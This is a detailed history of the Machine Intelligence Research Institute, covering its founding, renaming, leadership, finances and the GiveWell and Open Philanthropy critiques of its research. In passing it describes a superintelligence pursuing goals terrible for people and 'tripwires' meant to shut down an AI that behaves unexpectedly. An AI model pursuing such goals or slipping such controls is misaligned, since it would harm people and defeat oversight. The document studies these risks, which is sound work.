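# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: its history as an organisation

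## The institute's names, leaders and aims since 2000

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that focuses on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. Its founders set it up in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, usually shortened to Singularity Institute, and it kept that name until January 2013. They wanted to build a superintelligence themselves. Within a few years the institute had turned to studying how anyone could build one without disaster. Since 2023 it has worked mainly to persuade the public and governments that nobody should build one until the science is much better. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade.

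The word "singularity" in the institute's old name had two meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of the institute's founders, used it for the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good expected. In 1964 Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at all such work could design better machines still. jefftk (2026) reprints the passage in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean technology of every kind speeding up until, around the 2040s, it changes human life beyond recognition. *The Singularity Wars* (2013), a short history by Joshua Fox, a long-time follower of the institute, compares the two meanings. Confusion between them later contributed to the institute's change of name.

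### The founding and the change of mind

According to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 to carry out Yudkowsky's ideas. Yudkowsky was 20 and had been publishing designs for a superhuman AI online since 1998. On New Year's Day 2000 he had posted a *Plan to Singularity* to several futurist mailing lists. The Atkinses provided the first funding. The institute obtained tax-exempt status in April 2001. Yudkowsky (2001) announced this in an email, *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, which he signed as "Research Fellow".

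A longer version of the announcement, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, lists what the new organisation was studying. The list included "seed AI", a program that understands its own workings and repeatedly rewrites itself to become more capable, and Friendly AI, the institute's term for a superintelligence designed to be good for people. In July 2001 the institute began work on Flare, a programming language meant to help build a superhuman AI, but cancelled it in 2003.

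Yudkowsky had at first assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, which would mean that a superintelligence would be safe without special effort and should be built quickly. Sometime between 2000 and 2003 he concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and could be very good at achieving goals that are terrible for people. The institute called this the Friendly AI problem. Researchers now use a broader term, alignment, for the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend.

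The institute's move to this problem is usually dated to about 2003, but it is hard to say how sharp the turn was. Yudkowsky's first long treatment of the problem, *Creating Friendly AI*, came out in June 2001. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), reviewed MIRI in 2016 and also traced the institute's detailed public writing on the problem back to 2001. Over the next two years, the problem probably grew from one part of the engineering plan into the institute's reason for existing.

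### Four mission statements

US nonprofits report their income, spending and purpose each year on a tax return, the Form 990, and the institute's successive entries are a handy record of its aims. Timelines has collected the wording. For 2000 to 2006 the purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". (Nonprofits file the form after the year it covers, so the word "Friendly" is no proof of what the founders thought in July 2000.)

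In 2007 the institute changed its purpose to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", where "general" means able to take on any intellectual task. Its aims now also included supporting new research and a research community. Ben Goertzel became director of research that year, and in 2008 a grant from the institute helped to start OpenCog, an open-source project for general AI that he led. Google funded eleven interns to work on it that summer. The institute then lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

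The 2010 version put "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI first and added a much broader aim, to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology in general. MIRI rewrote the entry again in 2013, and that wording stood through 2015. The purpose was now to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", through research, public awareness and advice. Building such an intelligence, which had been the whole mission in 2000, came last in the list, to be done "as necessary" and with humane and stable goals.

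The institute did not always present this as a change. When it announced its new name, MIRI, in January 2013, it assured supporters that the mission "remains the same". In 2016, Open Philanthropy quoted the founding mission as being to help humanity "prepare for the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence", which is much milder than the mission on the tax return.

### Emerson, Vassar and the Singularity Summits

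In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". The institute filled the director's post first, with Tyler Emerson, who served from March 2004 until early 2009. On 2 February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, became a donor the following winter and joined its board of advisers in February 2006. The first Singularity Summit took place three months later.

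The Summit was a public conference that the institute ran every year from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel started it, and the first took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. It moved to San Francisco in 2007, San Jose in 2008 and New York in 2009, and then alternated between San Francisco and New York. Melbourne hosted offshoots from 2010.

Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke at Stanford, as did the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the novelist Cory Doctorow and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Later programmes were broader still, and included the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, Intel's Justin Rattner, the philosopher David Chalmers, the debunker James Randi, the quiz champion Ken Jennings and, in 2012, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke in 2010.

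Little of this was about Friendly AI. Fox thought that the Summit was "always off-topic" for the institute. Speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and even the institute's own people talked about rationality and scientific method. Fox saw the Summit's use as public relations, since famous speakers made the institute look more serious whether or not they shared its views.

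The *San Francisco Chronicle* described the first Summit as a "Bay Area coming-out party for the tech-inspired philosophy called transhumanism", the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. The Associated Press covered the 2007 meeting under the headline "What will happen when machines outthink us?", and in 2008 the *Inquirer* ran the headline "Intel's Rattner says the machines will get us in the end". Headlines are weak evidence, but these suggest that reporters saw the Summit as a show about the far future rather than news about a research problem.

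The Summit also drew people whom the institute had failed to convince. For example, GiveWell (2010), a charity evaluator, published a post in June 2010 whose writer believed that AI carried enormous risks but did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong choice for donors. The writer still planned to attend that summer's Summit and encouraged interested readers to consider going too.

Michael Vassar had by then replaced Emerson as the institute's leader, and he announced his title of president in February 2009. Vassar's personal changes are harder to identify than those of the other leaders. The institute started a Visiting Fellows Program in his first year, and the Summit was held in New York for the first time. Amy Willey Labenz, who had uncovered a theft from the institute as an intern in 2009, rose to chief operating officer and produced the last three Summits. Vassar left in 2012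 to found MetaMed, a company offering personalised medical advice.

### LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality

Yudkowsky, meanwhile, was still trying to attract those bright programmers. The message of April 2003 had mentioned a plan to do so with a book on rationality, which in this circle means the skill of weighing evidence well and avoiding the known errors of human judgement. The planned book became a series of blog posts. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it at great length. In February 2009 he used the posts to start a new site, LessWrong. He completed the series, known as the Sequences, that April.

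LessWrong became a discussion forum with a community around it. In its account of 2009, the institute, then known as SIAI, described the site as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many visiting fellows had first discovered the institute there. Yudkowsky also did outreach through a serial novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published from February 2010 to March 2015. Several of the institute's larger donors first came into contact with the institute through the novel.

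Fox granted that the rationality work had brought in smart and committed people, but he considered it a distraction as a strategy against the danger from AI. A commenter under his post replied that it had been deliberate. According to the commenter, writing about future technology had not turned up enough people who could think sensibly about the future, so Yudkowsky set out to gather and train them first and came back to AI afterwards. Fox had come across the institute's website by chance in 2005 and had assumed that others would do the same. He conceded that the rationality work "really did a much better job of bringing in good people".

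The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which trains people in these habits of thought, grew from the same work. It began inside the institute as the "Rationality Group", took its present name in spring 2012 and became a separate organisation late that year. Open Philanthropy, which also funded CFAR, noted that CFAR had received substantial initial support from MIRI. CFAR ran a summer fellows programme for MIRI in 2015, and from 2018 the two organisations held joint workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. By 2018, a team separate from MIRI was running LessWrong.

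### The sale of the Summit and the new name

Outsiders confused the Singularity Institute with Singularity University, another Bay Area organisation, dating from 2008. Singularity University taught and promoted next-generation technology, with Kurzweil as its driving force. Kurzweil was also on the Singularity Institute's board in some capacity until 2010, though the commenter who answered Fox believed, from the board's minutes, that for most of that time Kurzweil had not known he was on it. Apart from Kurzweil and the word "Singularity", the two organisations had almost nothing in common.

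In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit. According to MIRI, the institute agreed as part of the deal to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013, after what it described as market research. Researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and that a general name was safer because an organisation's activities can change. MIRI also liked that the name reflected its "shifting priorities toward more technical research". Fox saw a further advantage in dropping two embarrassing words from the name, since the software industry had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" after the field's slump in the early 1990s.

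According to Fox, the university bought the Summit and the entire "Singularity" brand. Neither Fox nor MIRI named the price. The university did not continue the Summit in its old form. EA Global took on some of the Summit's character. It is the conference of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good, using evidence and argument. Labenz, the former Summit producer, organised EA Global in some years.

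### The research years

Luke Muehlhauser was responsible for the sale and the new name. He had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November. He reformed the institute's management, improved its standing with donors and brought it closer to the effective altruists and to academic AI researchers. In April 2013 he announced that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI held five research workshops on logic, probability and reflection that year. It also published dozens of interviews with experts, but cut back on them in mid-2014 because each new one seemed to add less.

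MIRI and Open Philanthropy disagree slightly about the institute's past. In a 2025 appeal for donations, MIRI wrote that "Our main focus from 2000 to ~2022 was on technical research". Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that the institute had spent several years mainly on explaining the problem, through public writing, efforts to influence intellectuals and the Summits, and had taken up full-time technical research only in 2013.

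Open Philanthropy's version fits the facts better. Between 2006 and 2012 the institute ran seven Summits and built up a community of readers, and its staff have elsewhere described community-building as its main focus in those years. MIRI's renaming announcement describes "a singular focus on research" as new, made possible once CFAR had the rationality work and Singularity University had the Summit. MIRI staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's page before publication. The 2025 sentence is defensible if "focus" means the ultimate purpose of the outreach. As a description of people's daily work, it fits the years from 2013 on, and perhaps the first few years.

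Muehlhauser left in 2015 to become a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, and Nate Soares replaced him as executive director on 1 June. Soares had attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013 while working at Google and joined the staff a few months later. When he took over, the research team had three people, with a fourth due in August. In an online question-and-answer session with effective altruists the week after he took over, Soares said the biggest change would be "more engagement with the academic mainstream", and added that Muehlhauser would probably have gone the same way. He also said that policy and international coordination were the most neglected work on existential risk, though MIRI did not make policy a priority for another eight years. He reasoned that somebody also has to make sure the AI that gets built is aligned, and that an arms race makes this much harder.

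Under Soares, MIRI adopted a policy in November 2018 of keeping most of its research unpublished by default. By December 2020 it was reporting slow progress on the lines of work it had begun in 2017 and said it needed to change course. It also considered leaving the Bay Area for New Hampshire or the Toronto area, but in July 2021 it decided against moving because it was too unsure of its long-term strategy.

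### The reorganisation of 2023

In October 2023 MIRI announced new leaders and a new priority. Gretta Duleba, the new communications manager, wrote in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023) that the institute had turned towards "broad public communication" and that technical research was "no longer our top priority". Malo Bourgon formally became chief executive in June, after a trial that began in February, and Soares moved to the new post of president.

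Bourgon had joined the institute in 2012 as a programme management analyst, after a master's degree in engineering, and became chief operating officer and second-in-command in 2016. MIRI's full announcement said the change partly formalised an existing arrangement, since Soares had long concentrated on strategy and research while Bourgon ran the institute from day to day. Soares also said that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. But the sudden public attention to AI, he said, had opened social and political possibilities that he thought Bourgon was better placed to use.

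Bourgon, the new chief executive, still described MIRI as an organisation that studies "the technical challenges involved in making smarter-than-human AI systems safe" in a *Written statement* (2023) to a US Senate forum on AI, dated 29 November. A strategy published in January 2024 put policy and communication first. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

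Bourgon and Soares remain in the top two posts today. MIRI's *Team* page listed Bourgon as chief executive and Soares as president in spring 2026, and on 27 October Gioino (2026) still called Soares president in the *Fortune* article *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

The top post changed hands in 2009, 2011, 2015 and 2023, and each time it went to someone other than Yudkowsky. His formal positions have been co-founder, research fellow (later senior research fellow) and board member. The 2023 reorganisation also made him chair of the board, replacing Edwin Evans. MIRI said this reflected the "de facto reality" that his views carry great weight in its strategy. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical work was most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget to fund such work. The 2026 page lists Yudkowsky among the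 leaders and on the board as "Co-Founder", and gives none of the five board members the title of chair.

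## Who paid for it, what it spent and how many it employed

For most of its history the institute was very small. It spent about $645,000 in 2010, first passed $2 million a year in 2017, and spent $7.7 million in 2020. From 2010 to 2024 it spent about $53 million, roughly three-quarters of it after 2018. The yearly figures are in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page where the news organisation ProPublica collects data from the institute's tax returns.

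The table gives selected years. Net assets are what the institute owned minus what it owed. The figures up to 2024 are from its tax returns. For 2025, the spending is MIRI's estimate from that December, and the net assets are from the *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, its newest published accounts.

| Year | Income ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) | Staff |
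|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 4 full-time (February) |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 3 researchers (June) |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 | – |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 | – |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 | 31 employed during the year |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 | – |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 | 28 employed during the year |
| 2025 | – | about 7.1 | 12.37 | – |

The staff numbers are incomplete and easy to misread. A nonprofit's Form 990 counts everyone it employed at any point in the year, so the number can be higher than the size of the team on any one day. Intellispect, a website that republishes tax returns, gives 31 employees for 2021, and MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, appears to give 28. Neither number is comparable with the four full-time employees of early 2011, a count that also left out several visiting fellows, who received room and board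 and in some cases $1,500 a month. According to MIRI, the team was at its largest in 2020. At the end of 2025, about seven people worked full-time on communications, including Soares and Yudkowsky.

MIRI spends most of its money on salaries, which came to about $4.3 million of the $6.5 million it spent in 2024. Bourgon and Soares each received about $240,000 that year. Yudkowsky's pay was about $80,000 in 2011 and $188,000 in 2022, then rose to $573,000 in 2023 and $600,000 in 2024. MIRI had already paid the programmer Edward Kmett just under $600,000 in 2021, when it also spent $1.07 million on premises.

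### The Atkinses, Thiel and Tallinn

It is hard to say how much the Atkinses gave at the start. MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives lifetime totals, as of 30 April 2026, for donors of $5,000 or more who want recognition, and it does not list the Atkinses. The sums were probably modest, since the institute had about $32,000 at the end of 2004, according to *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's study of its tax returns for 2002 to 2009.

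Peter Thiel was the first large outside donor. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006 he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and donors gave enough to claim the full amount. A bigger campaign followed in May 2007. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported a $400,000 matching challenge "backed by" Thiel, but his recorded gift for 2007 was $125,000. Robert F. Zahra Jr gave almost as much that year, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000.

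*SIAI*, written by a prospective donor, found that the organisation relied heavily on a few large gifts, although the writer had expected many small ones. The organisation's savings at the end of 2009, when it also suffered a theft, would not have covered a year's spending. The writer advised it to save more and find more donors, but was impressed enough to decide to give.

Thiel's share was still large a year later. In notes on a conversation with the institute's staff in February 2011, Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of GiveWell, recorded income of $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, of which $250,000 had come from Thiel. That is between a third and a half. Thiel and later the Thiel Foundation went on giving until 2015, according to Timelines, and MIRI puts the foundation's total at $1,627,000. (Thiel has since become a critic of the institute.)

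The staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more money. They were still preparing for a project to build a Friendly AI, which they thought could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team. MIRI eventually spent that much a year, but on research into the problem and later on campaigning.

The Singularity Summit was the only other sizeable source of income in those years. It was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and take sponsors, and in 2010 it made a surplus. Income from programmes, nearly all of it from the Summit, came to $282,000 in 2011, or 30% of the total. ProPublica also lists income from sales of assets of $332,000 in 2012 and $366,000 in 2013, but none in 2010 or 2011. Some of this may have come from the sale of the Summit in December 2012, but ProPublica gives no breakdown.

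Jaan Tallinn, who helped to develop Skype, became a major donor in the winter of 2010–11. He and Edwin Evans, who later chaired MIRI's board, offered to match donations up to $125,000. In the Singularity Institute's appeal, Tallinn wrote that the importance of its work "cannot be overestimated". According to the staff, he had spent several days searching the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found nobody.

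Tallinn has now been giving for 15 years, longer than Thiel did. Much of his later money has come through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme that he mainly finances. The fund evaluates and recommends grants, and donors then pay for them. Through this process, Tallinn gave MIRI $280,000 in the first round of 2020 and $543,000 in the second. MIRI credits Tallinn with $1.63 million in all and the fund with $3.37 million, including any matching money their gifts attracted.

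### Open Philanthropy and the expansion of 2017 to 2020

Open Philanthropy gave much more than any of these donors. It made its first grant, of $500,000, in August 2016, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. In October 2017 it promised $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy lists a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years from February 2019, though Timelines lists the same grant as $2,112,500. The last and largest grant, in February 2020, was for $7,703,750 over two years. About $1.46 million of that came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, through a joint funding arrangement.

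The four grants add up to $14.6 million, using Open Philanthropy's own figure for 2019. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, puts the total at over $14.7 million by July 2022, and smaller grants probably explain the difference. MIRI's list gave a total of $15.9 million by April 2026.

MIRI used the new money to hire. It had planned to grow slowly to a budget of $3–4 million and then hold steady with 13 to 17 researchers. In its December 2017 appeal, MIRI (2017) dropped that ceiling and said it wanted about ten more research staff within two years, mostly software engineers. It expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, but it spent $3.7 million and $6.1 million.

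Ordinary donors gave less as the budget grew. MIRI's fundraisers brought in $2.5 million in 2017, $951,817 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. MIRI considered possible reasons in its review of the 2019 fundraiser, summarised by Timelines. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen, and a change in US tax law had led people to bunch several years' donations into one year. MIRI's policy of keeping research unpublished had made its work harder for donors to judge. Some former donors had stopped earning money to give away and gone to work on the problem themselves.

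MIRI also thought that donors now saw less need for their money, a view it had encouraged. In 2017 it told long-time supporters that, because its reserves were so much stronger, that year might be a better time than usual to consider funding other projects.

Such reliance could upset MIRI's budget. MIRI had included in its estimate of reserves $600,000 that it expected from another funder, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, in early 2020, but the grant turned out to be $300,000. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million at about the same time, which made the shortfall easy to absorb.

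### Cryptocurrency and the peak of 2021

Donors who had grown rich on cryptocurrency were the institute's other major source of money. The first was Jed McCaleb, the creator of Ripple, who gave $500,000 worth of its currency around January 2014. In 2017 an anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in ether, the Ethereum network's currency. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's inventor, gave $763,970 in that year's fundraiser, more than anyone else.

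MIRI left large surprise donations out of its targets for the 2017 fundraiser because it thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls". It received the largest windfall in its history less than four years later.

In May 2021, MIRI announced two gifts in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. An anonymous investor had given 3,001 MKR, tokens used to govern the cryptocurrency project MakerDAO, which MIRI had sold for $15,592,829. Buterin had unexpectedly given ether worth $4,378,159 the day before the announcement. According to the announcement, the anonymous investor had also given the $1.01 million in 2017. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page, which ranks its largest donors, now treats the investor and the 2017 donor as different people and dates the investor's gifts to 2018 and 2021.

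The two gifts of 2021 made up nearly four-fifths of that year's income of $25.6 million. MIRI spent only $6.8 million in the year, but it could not have spent all the rest, because the anonymous donor had limited it to $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available from 2025. Accounting rules counted the whole gift as income for 2021, which is why MIRI's income seems to fall sharply in 2022, when its work was continuing on money it already had.

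From 2022 to 2024 MIRI took in $5.3 million and spent $18.7 million. It paid the difference out of savings, and its net assets fell by about half from their peak. In 2024 it earned more from its investments ($619,000) than it received in donations ($596,000).

MIRI ran no formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. It had planned one for 2024, but MIRI (2024) reported at the end of the year that it still had just over two years of reserves, because it had spent less than expected and its stocks and bonds had done well. It forecast spending of $5.6 million for the year, though its tax return later showed $6.5 million.

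The money also let MIRI turn from research to campaigning without first finding donors for the new work. In its 2024 update, MIRI acknowledged that it did not know how many of the people who had funded its research in 2019 would support the new work. If too few did, it would have to "drastically change our plans and scale back our ambitions".

### The fundraiser of 2025 and the gifts of 2026

In December 2025, MIRI set out to raise $6 million. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves if it raised nothing more, and it wanted $16 million, enough for two years at the roughly $8 million it planned to spend in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would provide $1.6 million of the $6 million as a matching grant. The 2026 plan included about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which now included most of MIRI's work on government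 policy. Soares and Yudkowsky's bestseller had cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it had earned.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that the appeal raised $3.4 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the matching grant supplied the rest. Only $515,000 had arrived before Christmas Day, and $582,000 came on 31 December. New donors outnumbered returning ones by 195 to 155 but gave only 38% of the money.

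MIRI called its 2025 fundraiser its largest ever, which is true if matching money is counted. Without it, the 2017 fundraiser raised more. At most $300,000 of the $2.5 million raised in 2017 came from the main matching offer, so other donors gave about $2.2 million, compared with $1.8 million in 2025.

Two gifts then brought in far more than the fundraiser had. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal. Shortly afterwards Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's two main funders, gave $10 million. MIRI said all the new money had "roughly tripled" its reserves.

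A rough calculation (not MIRI's own) gives a slightly smaller increase. At $8 million a year, the expected $10 million would have lasted 15 months. The fundraiser and the two gifts added $16.3 million, bringing the total to $26.3 million, which is 2.6 times the original sum and enough for about three years and three months.

The audited accounts give a result closer to MIRI's. Net assets at the end of 2025 were $12.4 million. If that figure already includes the whole fundraiser, MIRI would have had about $9 million without it, and the new money multiplied this by 2.8. "Roughly tripled" is therefore fair, if a little generous. If MIRI grew as fast as it thought possible and spent $10 million a year, the top of its projections, the $26.3 million would run out sooner, in just over two and a half years.

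In December MIRI did not know whether it would add one or two people to its communications team or "many more", partly because it did not know what it could afford. After the gifts, it said it could be "much more confident in making new hires". It also no longer needed to spend much of 2026 raising money, as it had expected to. As of early November, MIRI's list of recent posts included no new fundraiser.

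This security again depends on very few people. Moskovitz and the anonymous donor supplied nearly 80% of the $16.3 million, while about 350 donors to the fundraiser supplied about 11%. MIRI counts 4,872 contributors over its whole history, but Open Philanthropy, Buterin and the anonymous donor of 2021 gave well over half of all donations it received between 2010 and 2024.

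## The dispute over whether its research was worth funding

On 11 May 2012 Holden Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. His post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, started an argument about the institute's research that lasted for years. GiveWell's readers had repeatedly asked about the institute, and before answering, Karnofsky had interviewed its staff, corresponded at length with Jaan Tallinn and read most of the Sequences. He wrote that GiveWell as a whole supported the decision but that the arguments were his own.

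### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute had achieved too little for its ambitions. It seemed to publish little for its size, and its core staff seemed busier with LessWrong posts and rationality training than with AI. When he interviewed the staff in February 2011, Vassar was planning a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects such as diet and nutrition.

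The institute also lacked impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed Karnofsky to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he could find no statement in which either agreed with the institute's particular views, and their talks at the Summits suggested that they disagreed. In correspondence that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn gave a better example, though it was only one remark. He quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google and was well placed to judge. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

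Karnofsky also complained that the institute avoided tests it could fail. Its goals were either very basic, such as designing a new website, or as vague as "publish more papers". He suggested that it try to produce a harmless invention with commercial value, so that customers would judge the result.

Karnofsky wrote that the institute's staff and supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational, but he expected unusually rational people to have more prizes, successful businesses or clear innovations to their names. He had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them. But he did not think they proved unusual rationality, just as good essays about what makes a basketball player do not prove that the essayist can play. He suspected that the belief also did harm, because it let the institute blame disagreement on its critics' poor reasoning instead of re-examining its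 own.

Finally, Karnofsky criticised the institute's management, above all over a theft. The institute lost $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. He saw this as a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and said the institute had never explained it properly in public. A LessWrong reader reprinted this part of his post for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. It is still unclear who took the money. Timelines quotes the institute's tax return, which mentions a contractor, and a July 2012 statement by Luke Muehlhauser, which mentions two former employees. Muehlhauser said the institute had by then won judgments against both for the full amount and recovered several thousand dollars.

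Karnofsky's post on the Singularity Institute also made three objections to its theory. First, he thought a superintelligence built to pursue a "Friendly" goal would probably end in disaster, even if a hundred of the world's best experts had checked the design. Second, he thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that, like Google Maps, shows people their options and leaves them to act. Third, he saw a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

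Some supporters argued that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument and noted that Vassar and Yudkowsky did too. He advised donors who cared about humanity's survival to put their money into a fund and wait for a better organisation, or for the institute to improve.

### The replies and the reforms

Muehlhauser, who had been executive director for six months, read the post in draft and conceded much of it, especially the criticism of the institute's past competence. He also admitted that the institute had never published a clear answer to the points on which he thought Karnofsky was wrong.

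In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser listed the reforms already under way. The institute had consolidated its bank accounts, which three or four people now checked regularly. He gave Labenz much of the credit for this. The institute also had a strategic plan and a donor database. Much of this was standard advice from a beginner's handbook on nonprofits, and some of it cost very little. When Muehlhauser called the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

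Yudkowsky was just as frank, writing that he "didn't have the ability to run this organization" and had known it, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Some readers admired his candour, but another worried that if the institute had ignored the basics of management, which anyone could look up, it might be ignoring the basics of AI too.

Muehlhauser defended the institute more firmly on its lack of research. He argued that a Friendly AI team would need far more money than the institute had, as well as gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem, so the institute had spent its time building a movement that could provide both. He granted that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their rationality, and said they had never tried very hard to get endorsements.

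Yudkowsky argued that making a superintelligent tool safe would require much the same specialists as making a safe AI that acted for itself, because people would be unable to check the tool's reasoning. If it recommended a DNA sequence that would produce a cure for cancer, for example, they would have to trust the recommendation. The institute wanted to bring these specialists together.

Karnofsky kept to his view. He replied that the broader an organisation's mission is, the more impressive the organisation ought to be, because donors have fewer definite products to judge it by. He also identified a deeper disagreement. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky seemed to think it enough that AI was an overwhelmingly important danger and that the institute compared well with the few other groups working on it, whereas Karnofsky wanted to compare the institute with every charity that asks for money.

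MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013 answered part of the criticism, since outsiders can check a proof. At a meeting with Karnofsky that October, according to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps starting on Facebook. Muehlhauser described small pilot projects to find out what worked in research and outreach.

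But a correct proof can still be useless, a difficulty Tallinn and Karnofsky had already run into in 2011. Tallinn wanted the institute to develop tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to behave unexpectedly. He admitted that their value was hard to judge because nobody knew when AI that needed them would arrive. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue. Even *SIAI*, which was written by a sympathetic donor, had asked how donors would verify the value of the core research.

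### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, and he said publicly that he had changed his mind about the importance of the risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy now called them "an outstanding cause", and years of informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to work on them. Open Philanthropy separately put great effort into assessing whether MIRI's own research deserved funding.

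MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All came from its main programme, Agent Foundations, which sought the mathematical principles of reliable reasoning and decision-making in machines. Four concerned "logical uncertainty", the problem of how to assign a sensible probability to a mathematical statement when proving or disproving it would take too much computing.

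Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the first four papers in detail. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. The fifth result was still unwritten, and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme and its relevance to safe AI.

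Reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on formal proof. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the five results, taken together, to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

With three or four researchers, MIRI had put in very roughly five researcher-years over the same period. The output looks poor for that much time, but the comparison is a little unfair. The team had also done other work, and Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, to learn what further hires might achieve.

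Open Philanthropy was less sure about the programme's relevance, but its impression was again unfavourable. The advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. The leading AI systems since then have all come from deep learning, so this doubt looks stronger now.

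MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time to discuss the work with its researchers. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm was hardly evidence about its progress, but MIRI also had no quick way to show a funder that it was succeeding. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to its own method of review. It noticed, however, that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. He may have understood the work better than the others, though he had also collaborated with MIRI.

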